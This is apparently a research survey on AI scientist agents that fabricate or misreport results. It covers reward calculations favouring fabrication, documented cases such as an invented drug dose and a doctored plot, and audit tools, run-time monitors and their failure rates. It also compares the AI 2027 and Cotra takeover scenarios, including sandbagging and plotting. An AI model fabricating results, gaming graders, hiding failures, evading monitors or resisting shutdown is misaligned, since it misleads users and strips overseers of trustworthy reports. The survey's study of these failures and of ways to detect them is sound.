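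In the online discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a commenter who works at an AI company accepted most of the description but disputed its tone. The commenter attributed the behavior to simple learned habits rather than a strategy, and thought current models had turned out better than many researchers once feared. Greenblatt largely agreed that current models were not scheming, but was less confident that anyone would notice if a model only very rarely covered up its mistakes.

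Another participant, who wrote *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), agreed that the problem was real and easier to observe than scheming. They thought progress on it was slower than the spread of AI into high-stakes work. The blog post argues that making models more honest will take much more computing power and research, not just one clever idea.

Others suggested that ability may be the more serious problem. If developers train away the visible overselling, a model may still produce wrong answers that both people and the model itself accept as correct. These errors would be harder to detect because there would be no misleading report to catch.

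### When fabrication pays

A simple calculation shows how the rewards could favour fabrication. Suppose an agent can't complete its task. It earns 0.2 for admitting failure, 1 for a fabricated success that the grader accepts, and −1 if the grader detects the fabrication. If *d* is the chance of detection, the average reward for fabricating is

(1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × (−1) = 1 − 2*d*

Fabrication has a higher average reward than honesty when 1 − 2*d* is greater than 0.2, which means when the chance of detection, *d*, is below 40%. If that chance is 10%, the average reward for fabrication is 0.8, four times the reward for honesty. If it is 50%, the average reward for fabrication is zero.

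If the reward for honest failure is *h* and the penalty for a detected fabrication is *c*, the threshold is (1 − *h*) / (1 + *c*). The numbers are invented, but changing them shows which rewards matter.

| Reward for admitting failure | Reward for a detected fabrication | Fabrication pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | 40% |
| 0.6 | −1 | 20% |
| −0.2 | −1 | 60% |
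| 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | −4 | 16% |

A grader that gives a detected fabrication the same zero as any other bad answer would have to catch at least 80% of fabrications to remove the incentive to fabricate. Giving more credit for honestly reporting failure lowers the required rate, and penalizing such reports raises it.

Most importantly, this model leaves out that an agent can learn to fabricate without calculating anything, including the chance of detection. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an impossible task during training. Eight admit failure and receive a reward of 0.2 each. The other two contain made-up results, perhaps from forgotten placeholders, and receive 1 each because the grader misses the fabrication. The average is 0.36. GRPO, a common training method, reinforces attempts that score above their group's average and discourages those that score below it. The fabricated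 attempts are 0.64 above the average and the honest ones are 0.16 below it, so training will make fabrication more likely.

The calculation also assumes that honest work can't succeed. If an honest attempt has a chance *q* of success, it is worth 0.2 + 0.8*q* on average, and the threshold falls to 0.4 × (1 − *q*). An agent that would succeed half the time gains from fabricating from the start only if the chance of detection is below 20%. Better ability could reduce fabrication in this way. But if the agent can try honestly first and fabricate only after failing, the threshold at that point is still 40%.

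Real agents can also use a substitute and disclose it, which may earn a reward somewhere between those for admitting failure and for succeeding. Separate training in honesty may outweigh these rewards. Only the detection rate during training shapes the model, so a journal that later catches a fabricated paper doesn't change the model unless its developer uses the case in further training.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a related threshold on small language models in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns *r* only if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without any check, so it can always earn *b* on a buggy program by bluffing. If the model finds a failing input with probability *p*, honesty earns more on average than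 bluffing when *pr* is greater than *b*. For example, a model that finds one 73.5% of the time, with *r* set to 1, would earn more by bluffing if *b* were 0.8.

This reverses the risk in the earlier example, because here honest work may fail and bluffing is certain to be rewarded. Comparing average rewards still predicted much of what happened. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run in which honesty initially earned more than bluffing ended with the model mostly bluffing. Most runs in which honesty initially earned much less did end that way. When honesty initially earned only slightly less, some models improved at the honest task quickly enough for honesty to earn more before bluffing took over.

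When the reward for the honest answer was very high, with *pr* three times *b*, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. By analogy, agents might give up on tasks they could finish if a developer rewarded admissions of failure too heavily. The experiments used models far smaller than current research agents and deliberately left one answer unchecked, so they show that rewards can teach models to bluff, but not how much of the bluffing in current agents comes from rewards.

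### Which findings show deception

Some of these cases meet the stricter test for deception, because the agent's report contradicts information in its own record. In a medical task that Guo and colleagues describe, the log contains "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave a specific dose of the drug Xarelto with a plausible explanation. Other agents wrote entire medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file names and analysed them as if they had downloaded them. The 13 runs with hidden synthetic data in *SciIntegrity-Bench* also meet this test, since the agents had generated the data themselves. An agent can do all this without a long-term plan. The examples from Guo and colleagues are hand-picked, so their overall rates of unreported failure are not rates of deception.

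A reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quotes a case from ordinary research. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz was writing a theoretical paper with Claude and asked for a plot with an uncertainty band based on three sources of variation. Claude dropped one source because it made the band too large, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. Schwartz wrote that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn’t notice". The changes are good evidence that the plot was misleading, but it is Schwartz's interpretation that Claude hoped he wouldn't notice.

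The explanation for the false claims of complete reviews is less certain. Smyth and colleagues compared each claim with the agent's own transcript, so an agent that did all the reading itself had the true information available. Where helper agents did the reading, the main agent may have repeated a false summary. Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent in either case.

An agent may also have the information but not use it when writing. In one experiment, after bluffing had become the model's usual behavior, Bottman and Oblomkov examined its internal numbers with a probe, a simple statistical tool they had fitted before the training. The probe could still read the correct answer, so training had changed what the model reported without erasing what it could work out. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the false answers, although the probe can't show that the model was trying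 to deceive.

Plain error is a better explanation for a wrong formula, a misplaced baseline score or a real paper credited to the wrong author. It also fits the overoptimistic summaries that Trehan and Chopra found, at least when a later agent never saw the raw logs. The typed-in outputs in *PRBench* may or may not be plain error. The agent created the substitutes, but someone would have to examine the run to find out whether it later presented them as real while it still had access to the record of where they came from.

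Asking a model directly can sometimes reveal unfinished work. Greenblatt found that when asked whether they had completed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they had not. They may have had this information all along, or the question may have prompted them to check their work for the first time. But a model's answer isn't always reliable. A commenter in the same discussion described a test in which Claude Mythos Preview never started a subtask and, when the user asked about the delay, made up technical details and discouraged the user from checking.

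## Catching fabrication: reviewers, audits and publication rules

An agent's own account of its work is unreliable, so an overseer needs other evidence. Most peer reviewers, human or automated, read only the paper. An auditor may also have the code, result files and run log, and some newer tools monitor the agent while it works. Each kind of access reveals faults that the others miss, and some errors have got past all of them.

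### What reviewers find in the paper alone

The Agents4Science conference used AI reviewers and made their reviews public. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared these reviews with the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore had found by checking 38 of the papers against their code. They used an LLM judge to look for any sign that a review had questioned each claim, and found one for only 142 claims (13.8%).

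| Type of fabrication | Claims found by FabScore | Share questioned by AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 32.5% |

Fabricated experiments are the hardest fabrications to notice because the paper can describe a sound procedure that the code never follows. Of the 49 reviews that questioned a fabricated claim, 31 pointed to a contradiction within the paper and only two to a mismatch between the paper and the code.

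The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because one serious objection is enough to reject a paper and a reviewer has no reason to list every false number in a table. The study doesn't report how many of the 38 papers had a review that questioned at least one fabrication, which would be a better measure of whether the reviews worked. The figures also depend on matching by a single LLM judge, and they leave out any fabrication that FabScore missed.

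### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues tested whether access to logs and code helps an auditor detect faults. For each of the four faults they had studied in AI scientist systems, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault. They gave the auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rules for recognising that fault and had it classify each project as having the fault or not, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

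| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaking test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the paper. The auditor's accuracy rose most for leaked test data, probably because the code shows which data the program trained on, while a paper usually states only that the training and test sets were separate.

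An accuracy of 74% is still too low to justify accusing anyone. The auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the clean ones. Suppose 100 of a conference's 1,000 submissions have one of these faults. The auditor would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of the flagged papers would be faulty. A conference could use such a tool to choose which papers to examine, but not which to reject.

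The test also differs from a real audit. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and changing the logs to match. The auditor knew which fault to look for each time. It also received the logs and code together, so the overall figures don't separate their effects.

### Tracing a number to the right result

A simple way to check a number is to search the agent's files for it. In *Beyond fabrication*, this method accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that lacked support, because most of them were real numbers in the wrong place. The researchers therefore built a checker that uses fixed rules, not a language model, to test whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes.

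The checker first extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with its context. The context is the row label, column heading and caption for a number in a table, and the surrounding words for a number in the text. The checker then indexes the numbers in the machine-written result files, along with their labels and file names. It ignores the agent's prose and code because a number there may not have come from an experiment.

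Next, the checker finds every entry that rounds to the reported number and scores it by the words the two contexts share:

score = shared words / √(words in the paper's context × words in either context)

Suppose the paper's context has nine different words, the entry's label has four, and three appear in both. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 3/√90, or about 0.32. The strict setting requires at least 0.12.

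In a file full of similar numbers, a wrong entry can score well by chance. The last step therefore repeats the search with ten nearby false values, called decoys. For a reported value of 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the reported value only if it scores higher than every decoy.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify it. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

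The researchers tested the checker against their hand-labelled sample of 211 results. It certified 85, and the annotators had traced 78 of those to the right source (92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%). The other seven were unsupported numbers that it wrongly certified. On papers set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were correct. However, the checker certifies only about a quarter of all results.

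The annotators had traced 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers to the right source, so an editor who treated "not verified" as "false" would wrongly reject 80 sound numbers to catch 46 unsupported ones. The checker misses sound numbers because a sentence with several results dilutes the score, a grid of similar results gives the decoys good scores too, and a log line with a vague label can outrank the correct entry.

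Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did (95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's seven. Outside the tuning data, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable. The researchers suggest using the checker to certify the numbers it can and a language model to sort the rest for human review.

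A certified number can still come from a worthless experiment. If a script saves a hard-coded 0.85 under the label "success_rate", the checker will probably certify it because the source is clearly labelled. The method is good at catching mixed-up numbers, but someone still has to read the code to find values that were typed in instead of measured.

### Gates that block unsupported claims

A gate prevents an agent from delivering a report until its claims have evidence. EviBound, an early example, requires the agent's task to specify in advance what evidence will count, then checks that the run finished and the required files exist. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that EviBound eliminated claims with missing files in a test of eight tasks written by EviBound's own developer. With no failures in eight tasks, the true failure rate could still be around 30%. A larger problem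 is that EviBound would approve a result produced with the wrong formula or random data, as long as the program finished normally and saved the right file.

VeriLoop, Yang and colleagues' own system, also checks the contents of the files. It keeps a ledger of claims, each of which starts as "proposed" and becomes "supported" only after passing seven checks. For example, the log must exist and show that the run finished, and the agent must not have reworded the claim since the latest evidence was added. Some checks are weaker because they rely on what the agent declares, such as which seeds it planned to run.

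Two programs then examine the report and code. One traces numbers to the logs and checks their signs. If a table row cites a particular log, the number has to appear in that log. The other program reads the code without running it and looks for suspicious patterns, such as typed-in scores or random data that the code generates when a file is missing. Finally, a language model audits the original files without access to the agent's persuasive summary. The report goes out only if it passes all three checks.

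Yang and colleagues tested this on 16 completed projects, nine clean and seven defective. The two programs blocked five of the seven defective projects and wrongly blocked two of the nine clean ones. The report from one of the five gave a wrong sales total, but the programs would have blocked it even with the correct total, because it had converted other amounts to different units. In one of the wrongly blocked projects, the agent had openly calculated a confidence interval from logged error counts but had not logged the interval itself.

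The programs missed two defects. In one project, a script divided each data segment's errors by the size of the whole sample, which made every error figure wrong, though the script appeared to run normally. In the other, the conclusion went further than the evidence allowed. As the auditor, OpenAI's Codex caught both defects and produced no false positives. Claude Sonnet missed the division error in all six attempts.

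These results probably overstate how well the programs work, because the researchers finished the rules while looking at the 16 projects and had planted five of the seven defects themselves. Without changing the rules further, they then ran the programs on new tasks from *SciIntegrity-Bench*. The programs wrongly flagged only 2 of 289 numbers in 18 completed reports. But all 18 reports were honest, so the test can't show how many defects the programs would catch in new work.

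Tracing numbers does little to stop overstated conclusions. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a paper-writing system whose ledger also records how far each claim extends and lists broader conclusions that the study did not test. An agent that tested only logistic regression therefore can't write about "linear classifiers" in general. The writing agents may state only what the ledger contains, but another agent compiles the ledger, so an error there could still pass the system's checks and reach the paper.

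### Correcting an agent during the run

A check at the end of a run can stop a false report, but by then the agent may have spent days on a faulty experiment. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) tried to catch problems earlier. Their monitor, a second agent running GLM-5.3, reads the record of the run in sections as it grows. It keeps notes on the task's goals, its constraints and the results so far, and checks the working agent's plans, experiments and claims against them. When the monitor has enough evidence of a violation, another program sends the working agent a message at the next opportunity.

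Some false claims become visible only in the final report, so when the agent tries to finish, the system keeps the session open until the monitor has read everything. The system then sends any remaining problems back to the agent to correct. This can repeat, within limits on time and number of rounds.

The researchers compared 60 monitored runs with 60 unmonitored runs of the same tasks by the same agents. They counted violations of 14 types, including invented citations, exaggerated contributions and tuning on test data. Unmonitored runs ended with an average of 14.9 unresolved violations, compared with 9.4 for monitored runs, a reduction of 36.8%. The monitored runs had 328 fewer violations in total, and invented citations, misrepresented citations and misleading reports of results accounted for 198 of that difference.

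In 8 of the 60 pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one. The researchers examined all 67 violations left in those eight monitored runs.

| Why the violation remained | Share of the 67 |
|---|---|
| The monitor did not detect it | 85.1% |
| The time limit expired before the feedback arrived | 10.4% |
| The agent did not repair it fully | 4.5% |

Agents usually responded to feedback when they got it, so better detection would help most. Detection is harder during a run than afterwards, because the monitor has to work quickly and sees only part of the record. Two runs of the same task can differ by chance, so monitoring may not have caused the increase in those eight pairs.

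The 36.8% may be too favourable because the final count relied partly on GLM-5.3, the same model used as the monitor. In the slower detector that produced the count, GLM-5.3 read the whole record, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked its findings and looked for omissions. On 60 other runs annotated by experts, 87% of this detector's findings were correct, and it found 83% of the violations. But both the monitor and the first stage of the count could miss violations that GLM-5.3 tends to overlook. Even by this count, an average monitored run still contained more than nine violations.

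### Records that auditors can search

An auditor can miss the relevant line even in a complete log. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, report and version of its code in an organised series of checkpoints. Separate audit agents can search this record, trace a claim to its evidence or rerun an analysis.

To test the value of organised records, the researchers took 50 claims from each of three systems that had built programs to classify variable stars. They altered 25 of each system's claims to make the results look better. Auditors using GPT-5.6 Sol then searched for the false claims. The researchers scored the auditors by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that were flagged. A perfect auditor scores 1, and one that flags everything would score 0.67 here.

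The auditors scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and lower with those of the two rival systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent. Without any records, they scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's claims.

The evidence for the errors that GPT-5.6 Sol missed in the rivals' records was present but hard to find. One altered claim raised the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in a separate file that the obvious summary file only pointed to. Another change removed a warning that the coding agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

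Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors in a paper with planted mistakes. Four had the paper and code, while the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. The first group reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. The second group reported 33, of which 14 matched. Some of the other reported problems may also have been real. The groups were tiny, and the design can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the extra records. Still, the first group clearly struggled to find the planted errors, even with the full code.

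An audit agent also found a serious fault that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for a protein-prediction task despite an instruction to avoid it. The researchers traced the download to one round, restored the checkpoint from before that round, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the rest of the project. Without checkpoints, they would probably have had to discard the whole run.

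### The experiment with 936 agents

In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues from the research-sharing site alphaXiv and many universities published a much larger test of how agents check each other. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a paper server and chat rooms for twelve weeks. People provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used fairly small language models so that other agents could rerun them.

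The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents announced a total of 32 corrections to their own work before publishing it, often within hours of the original claim. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This fits the suspicion that agents report more honestly when they have no score to beat, although the experiment had no comparison group that rewarded only success.

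A ledger of this kind shows that the paper matches the files, but not that the files came from a sound experiment. When the reviewers for the agents' own journal stopped working during a credit outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to check, and another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, so its output files would have matched a false paper.

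The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the method's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Reviewers who read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions stated the limitation. In the editor's words, such reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". This could discourage authors from disclosing weaknesses, since they get the same criticism as authors who hide them.

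A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests based on criticisms that reviewers considered major (49%) and in 24 of the 120 based on minor ones (20%). Running the code therefore helped to identify the serious criticisms, because the reviewers' ratings were only a rough guide.

The agents were worse at interpreting numbers than at reproducing them. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, in one case plotting thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger would trace those plotted points to real files.

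According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. That finding deserves caution because it comes from two Gemini models that rated the text of the papers, and all 21 text-only judges that the researchers tested in the same experiment failed a basic check with scrambled text. Maier also reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

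### Checking papers produced in volume

Much of this checking was possible because the agents shared their code and chose experiments that others could rerun with few resources. A pipeline that publishes many papers may do neither. A University of Zurich project, for example, has produced more than 200 AI-written economics papers, and at that scale even a good checker leaves people with a lot to review. The 99 papers in *Beyond fabrication* that the checker could process contained about 147 numerical claims each. At that rate, 200 papers would contain about 29,000 claims. If the checker certified 23% of them, more than 22,000 would still need another form of review.

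Economics papers also raise the problem of selective reporting, which a ledger of published numbers can't detect. If an agent runs dozens of analyses, as Claude Code did in Alizadeh and colleagues' test, and reports only the most favourable, every published number will still trace to a real file. A reader can see the selection only if the record includes the analyses the agent left out.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that anyone who runs agents across whole fields should plan and fund checking together with production. FARS comes closer to this than most pipelines, but its human reviewers covered only 140 of the 166 papers.

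### Rules on logs and code, and objections to them

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any paper by an AI scientist system, and audit both. Existing penalties for invented references depend on mistakes visible in the paper. A reviewer with the logs and code could also find an undisclosed change of dataset or discarded runs.

The rule would work best if it covered failed and abandoned runs as well as the final code. Authors should also state which decisions a person made, since the code can't show whether an agent or a person entered a false value.

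Other proposals apply at publication. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) compares several of them, including SIP-RC, a set of release rules from July 2026. Under SIP-RC, a person has to approve an exact version of the files, identified by a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Approval makes that person responsible for the version but doesn't ensure that they have read it. The developers have tested some of the mechanisms but have not yet run their planned comparison of the complete system.

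One objection is cost. Automated reading is now very cheap. The journal in the 936-agent experiment spent $52.65 on 1,408 reviews, about four cents each. But storing large records and rerunning experiments can be much more expensive. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* failed to process 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too large or took too long to search. Chen, Zhao and colleagues note that FabScore can't practically rerun very long experiments.

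Random audits would take less work than auditing every paper. If a journal examined a random tenth of its AI-written papers in full, a researcher who submitted one paper would have a 10% chance of being audited, while a pipeline that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.9²⁰). Random audits would therefore put the most pressure on those who publish many papers.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete log may contain patient records, passwords or unpublished ideas. Authors could give the journal a hash of the log when they submit the paper and show the log only to a trusted auditor. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the log since submission, but not that it was accurate. A dishonest author could remove faults from the log before submitting the hash, much as Luo and colleagues edited logs to plant faults for their test. A log is better evidence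 if separate software writes it where neither the agent nor the author can change it.

An AI auditor may overlook the same errors as the AI author. Maier reports that many of the 936 agents ran on the same model families and shared blind spots. Auditing with a different model only partly solves this. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Tae-Eun Song in which a single review by a different model was not consistently better than one by the same model. Combining the two reviews raised the share of errors found from 42.7% to 56.7%.

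*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) has the same weakness in its own methods. Claude designed, ran and wrote up its studies under a human author's direction, and no person rated or adjudicated anything in them. AI reviewers did find real faults, including a program that misread some of its data. One study needed 21 rounds of review, and the 20th still turned up substantive problems. The paper acknowledges that this process could miss the kind of defect that "looks right to a language model". Rule-based programs don't share that weakness, but in VeriLoop's test they missed both the wrong division and the overstated conclusion, so people who know the subject still need to check some papers in full.

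## Takeover scenarios compared with the record

In two well-known scenarios of AI takeover, AI systems do more research than people can check and later seize control. Both begin with developers rewarding a model for work that looks good, which teaches it to mislead them about its results. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess about the next few years, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It tells the story month by month. Cotra made a more general version of the argument in 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*.

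### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI models to speed up its own AI research. An early model, Agent-1, appears in late 2025. OpenBrain trains it to follow a rulebook, the Spec, and hopes this will make it honest, so that it won't make up citations or fake finished tasks to get better ratings. This only partly works. Agent-1 often tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed. The company's safety researchers wonder whether it is honest in general or only about things its training can check.

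In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman programmer called Agent-3 in March 2027 and runs 200,000 copies of it. Some of its training has a thousand copies work together on research challenges, with the instruction "The more impressive it is, the higher your score." A grader who can't repeat the research has to judge partly by appearances, so a result that only looks impressive may score as well as a valid one.

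By April, Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up failures more skilfully than earlier models. It sometimes p-hacks to make dull results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it also sometimes "fabricates data entirely". OpenBrain sees fewer of these incidents as training continues, but can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

People can't settle the question by checking Agent-3's work, because they need several days to verify one day of it. If they need three, a team that works every day will have verified ten days of work after a month, with another 20 days' worth waiting. The older Agent-2 helps with the checking, but it understands less than Agent-3.

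OpenBrain plans to align Agent-3 (make it follow the Spec in the intended way), verify that this worked, and then use Agent-3 to align its successor. The verification is inconclusive, but the company goes ahead anyway. Agent-3 seeks approval, aiming for what will look good to its overseers instead of what is true or useful. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that it is not scheming against the company at this point.

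The plot against OpenBrain begins with Agent-4 in September 2027. Its training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and it develops the goals of continuing AI research, gaining influence and avoiding being shut down. It deliberately does poor work on the safety research that might expose it, and plans to make the next model loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain finds warning signs, and the story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and people stay in control, and another in which it races on and loses control to its AI systems.

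Agent-3's dishonesty matters to this plot mainly because its research concerns whether Agent-4 is safe. Other scientists can repeat a drug trial if an agent falsifies the result, but OpenBrain has few other ways to find out whether Agent-4 is safe if Agent-3 misleads it.

### A model trained on human approval

Cotra describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on tasks such as mathematics, programming and business advice, with rewards based largely on people's judgements of its work. Cotra argues that a takeover would be more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this style of training can produce models capable of frontier science, and companies take only basic safety measures. Cotra adopts the first and third assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not as predictions.

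The argument depends on people making systematic mistakes when they grade work. If a grader wrongly believes something, agreeing with the mistake scores higher than correcting it. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when Alex would score higher by hiding evidence that the Earth moves around the Sun. Alex also understands how its training works and what its graders can see. It therefore learns to make its behaviour look as good as possible to them, while knowingly ignoring what they want whenever that scores higher. Cotra calls this "playing the training game" and lists p-hacking among the human parallels, along with office politics and tax avoidance.

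Cotra accepts that this does limited harm in the laboratory, since employees and politicians do similar things all the time. The danger comes when Magma releases many copies of Alex to do research. The copies soon work too fast for anyone to follow, and the company has to base its rewards on crude signs such as rising profits. When people ask for logs or bug reports, Alex could show them "complicated and impressive-looking records that are totally made up". At some point, Alex gains more by taking control of the rewards than by continuing to please the people who give them.

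In *AI 2027*, a new round of training turns Agent-3, which seeks approval, into Agent-4, which plots against its makers. Alex, the model in Cotra's scenario, would be both. It can continue with the same strategy, which becomes dangerous when its circumstances change. Developers who expected to see the model's character worsen first might therefore get no warning.

### How the documented cases compare

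| Point of comparison | Agent-3 | Alex | Documented research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of falsehood | P-hacking, invented data, hidden failures | Flattering falsehoods, later entire false records | All of Agent-3's, plus mix-ups, coding errors and false citations |
| Motive | Approval | Reward, pursued knowingly | Often unclear, sometimes a higher score |
| Concealment | Skilled and improving | Skilled | Mostly crude, with some careful omissions |
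| Who is misled | The company that trains it | The company that trains it | Users, reviewers, readers and other agents |
| Trend | Fewer incidents detected | Fewer incidents detected | Some newer models do better in integrity checks |

Kokotajlo and colleagues described kinds of falsehood that real agents produce. Most of these were not new predictions, because The AI Scientist had already made up tables of ablation results in 2024. But the fictional Agent-3 is already a superhuman programmer when it fabricates data, whereas the real systems that did so often couldn't get their own experiments to run. An agent that fabricates data may therefore be far from capable of a takeover.

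The scenarios also leave out much of what auditors find. Lee and colleagues found results that had been typed in and presented as computed in two of 135 papers, but found contradictions between the paper and the recorded evidence in 85. Many of these contradictions are genuine numbers reported in the wrong place. Approval-seeking can explain why an agent would report the result from its best seed as an average, but not why it would credit a paper to the wrong author.

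Approval-seeking is closest to what Greenblatt calls "apparent-success-seeking", and to the behaviour of the two agents in InnovationEval that reran their training to get higher scores. Their transcripts show that they recognised what the extra runs would do, so their behaviour is also close to Cotra's training game. Most other cases could have a simpler explanation, such as lost context or an instruction never to stop. Even The AI Scientist's attempt to extend its time limit may have been only an attempt to remove an error message.

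Approval-seeking agents can behave honestly. The agents in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' experiment gave up their most attractive claims, but this doesn't rule out approval-seeking. Their reviewers would accept a well-supported negative result, so an agent that only wanted approval also had good reason to give up such claims.

The documented agents are much worse at concealment than the fictional ones. Some left evidence of the fabrication in their own code comments and logs, which an agent planning to fool its auditors would probably have removed. In the more skilful cases, the agents mostly left information out, as in the InnovationEval write-ups.

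The most serious attempt at concealment occurred outside research writing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together to fool an automated scorer and looked for ways to alter their own records. This resembles Alex's false logs, but the agents were trying to pass a test, and METR doesn't describe an attempt to take over the company.

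The record could also make agents look clumsier than they are, since researchers can describe only the fabrications they find. In tests with planted errors, such as the one by Queen and colleagues, auditors missed some of the errors even when the evidence was in the files.

The scenarios also differ from the record in who is misled. Agent-3 and Alex fool the people who decide their rewards, so each successful lie makes another more likely. Most documented fabrications misled a conference reviewer or a reader, whose mistakes don't change the model unless its developer trains on their judgements. Those cases show what the models had already learned, but they don't show training making the problem worse.

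### Two readings of a falling rate

OpenBrain's dilemma comes from the fact that it can count only the incidents it detects:

detected incidents = actual incidents × share detected

Suppose an agent fabricates results in 100 of 1,000 projects, 50 of them crudely and 50 subtly. Checkers catch 90% of the crude fabrications and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 45 + 5 = 50. After the agent receives further training, they find only 10. The agent may have become more honest, fabricating results in just 20 projects with the same mix (9 + 1 = 10). Or it may still fabricate results in 100 projects, but always subtly (10% of 100 = 10).

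Punishing the detected cases could produce either result. With the rewards from the earlier example and these detection rates, the average reward is −0.8 for a crude fabrication, 0.8 for a subtle one and 0.2 for admitting failure. Training would therefore discourage crude fabrication and encourage the subtle kind. Cotra makes the same argument about early attempts to seize power, and expects that penalizing the attempts Magma catches would make Alex more patient.

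The two explanations predict different mixtures among the cases that checkers still find. In this example, nine of the ten will be crude if the agent has become more honest, whereas all ten will be subtle if it has become better at hiding. In practice, the mixture has moved towards faults that are harder to see. Simulated or typed-in values were common in the papers that FabScore examined, but rare in the newer papers by Lee and colleagues' agents. Better concealment could explain this change, but so could better ability, because an agent whose experiments run successfully has less reason to invent results. The two studies also used different tasks.

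Comparisons on the same tasks favour the more hopeful explanation. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the integrity check more often than older models from the same companies. The judge had the code and logs, so an agent that lied could not have passed through careful wording alone. It would also have needed misleading logs or a fault in the code that the judge overlooked.

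These results are good evidence of improvement on things an auditor can check. Agent-3 has that kind of honesty too. It passes OpenBrain's tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, but it tells people what they want to hear on harder questions. GPT-6 Astra shows a milder form of the same problem. It led the integrity test, but in InnovationEval it never mentioned the existing method that its own method probably drew on.

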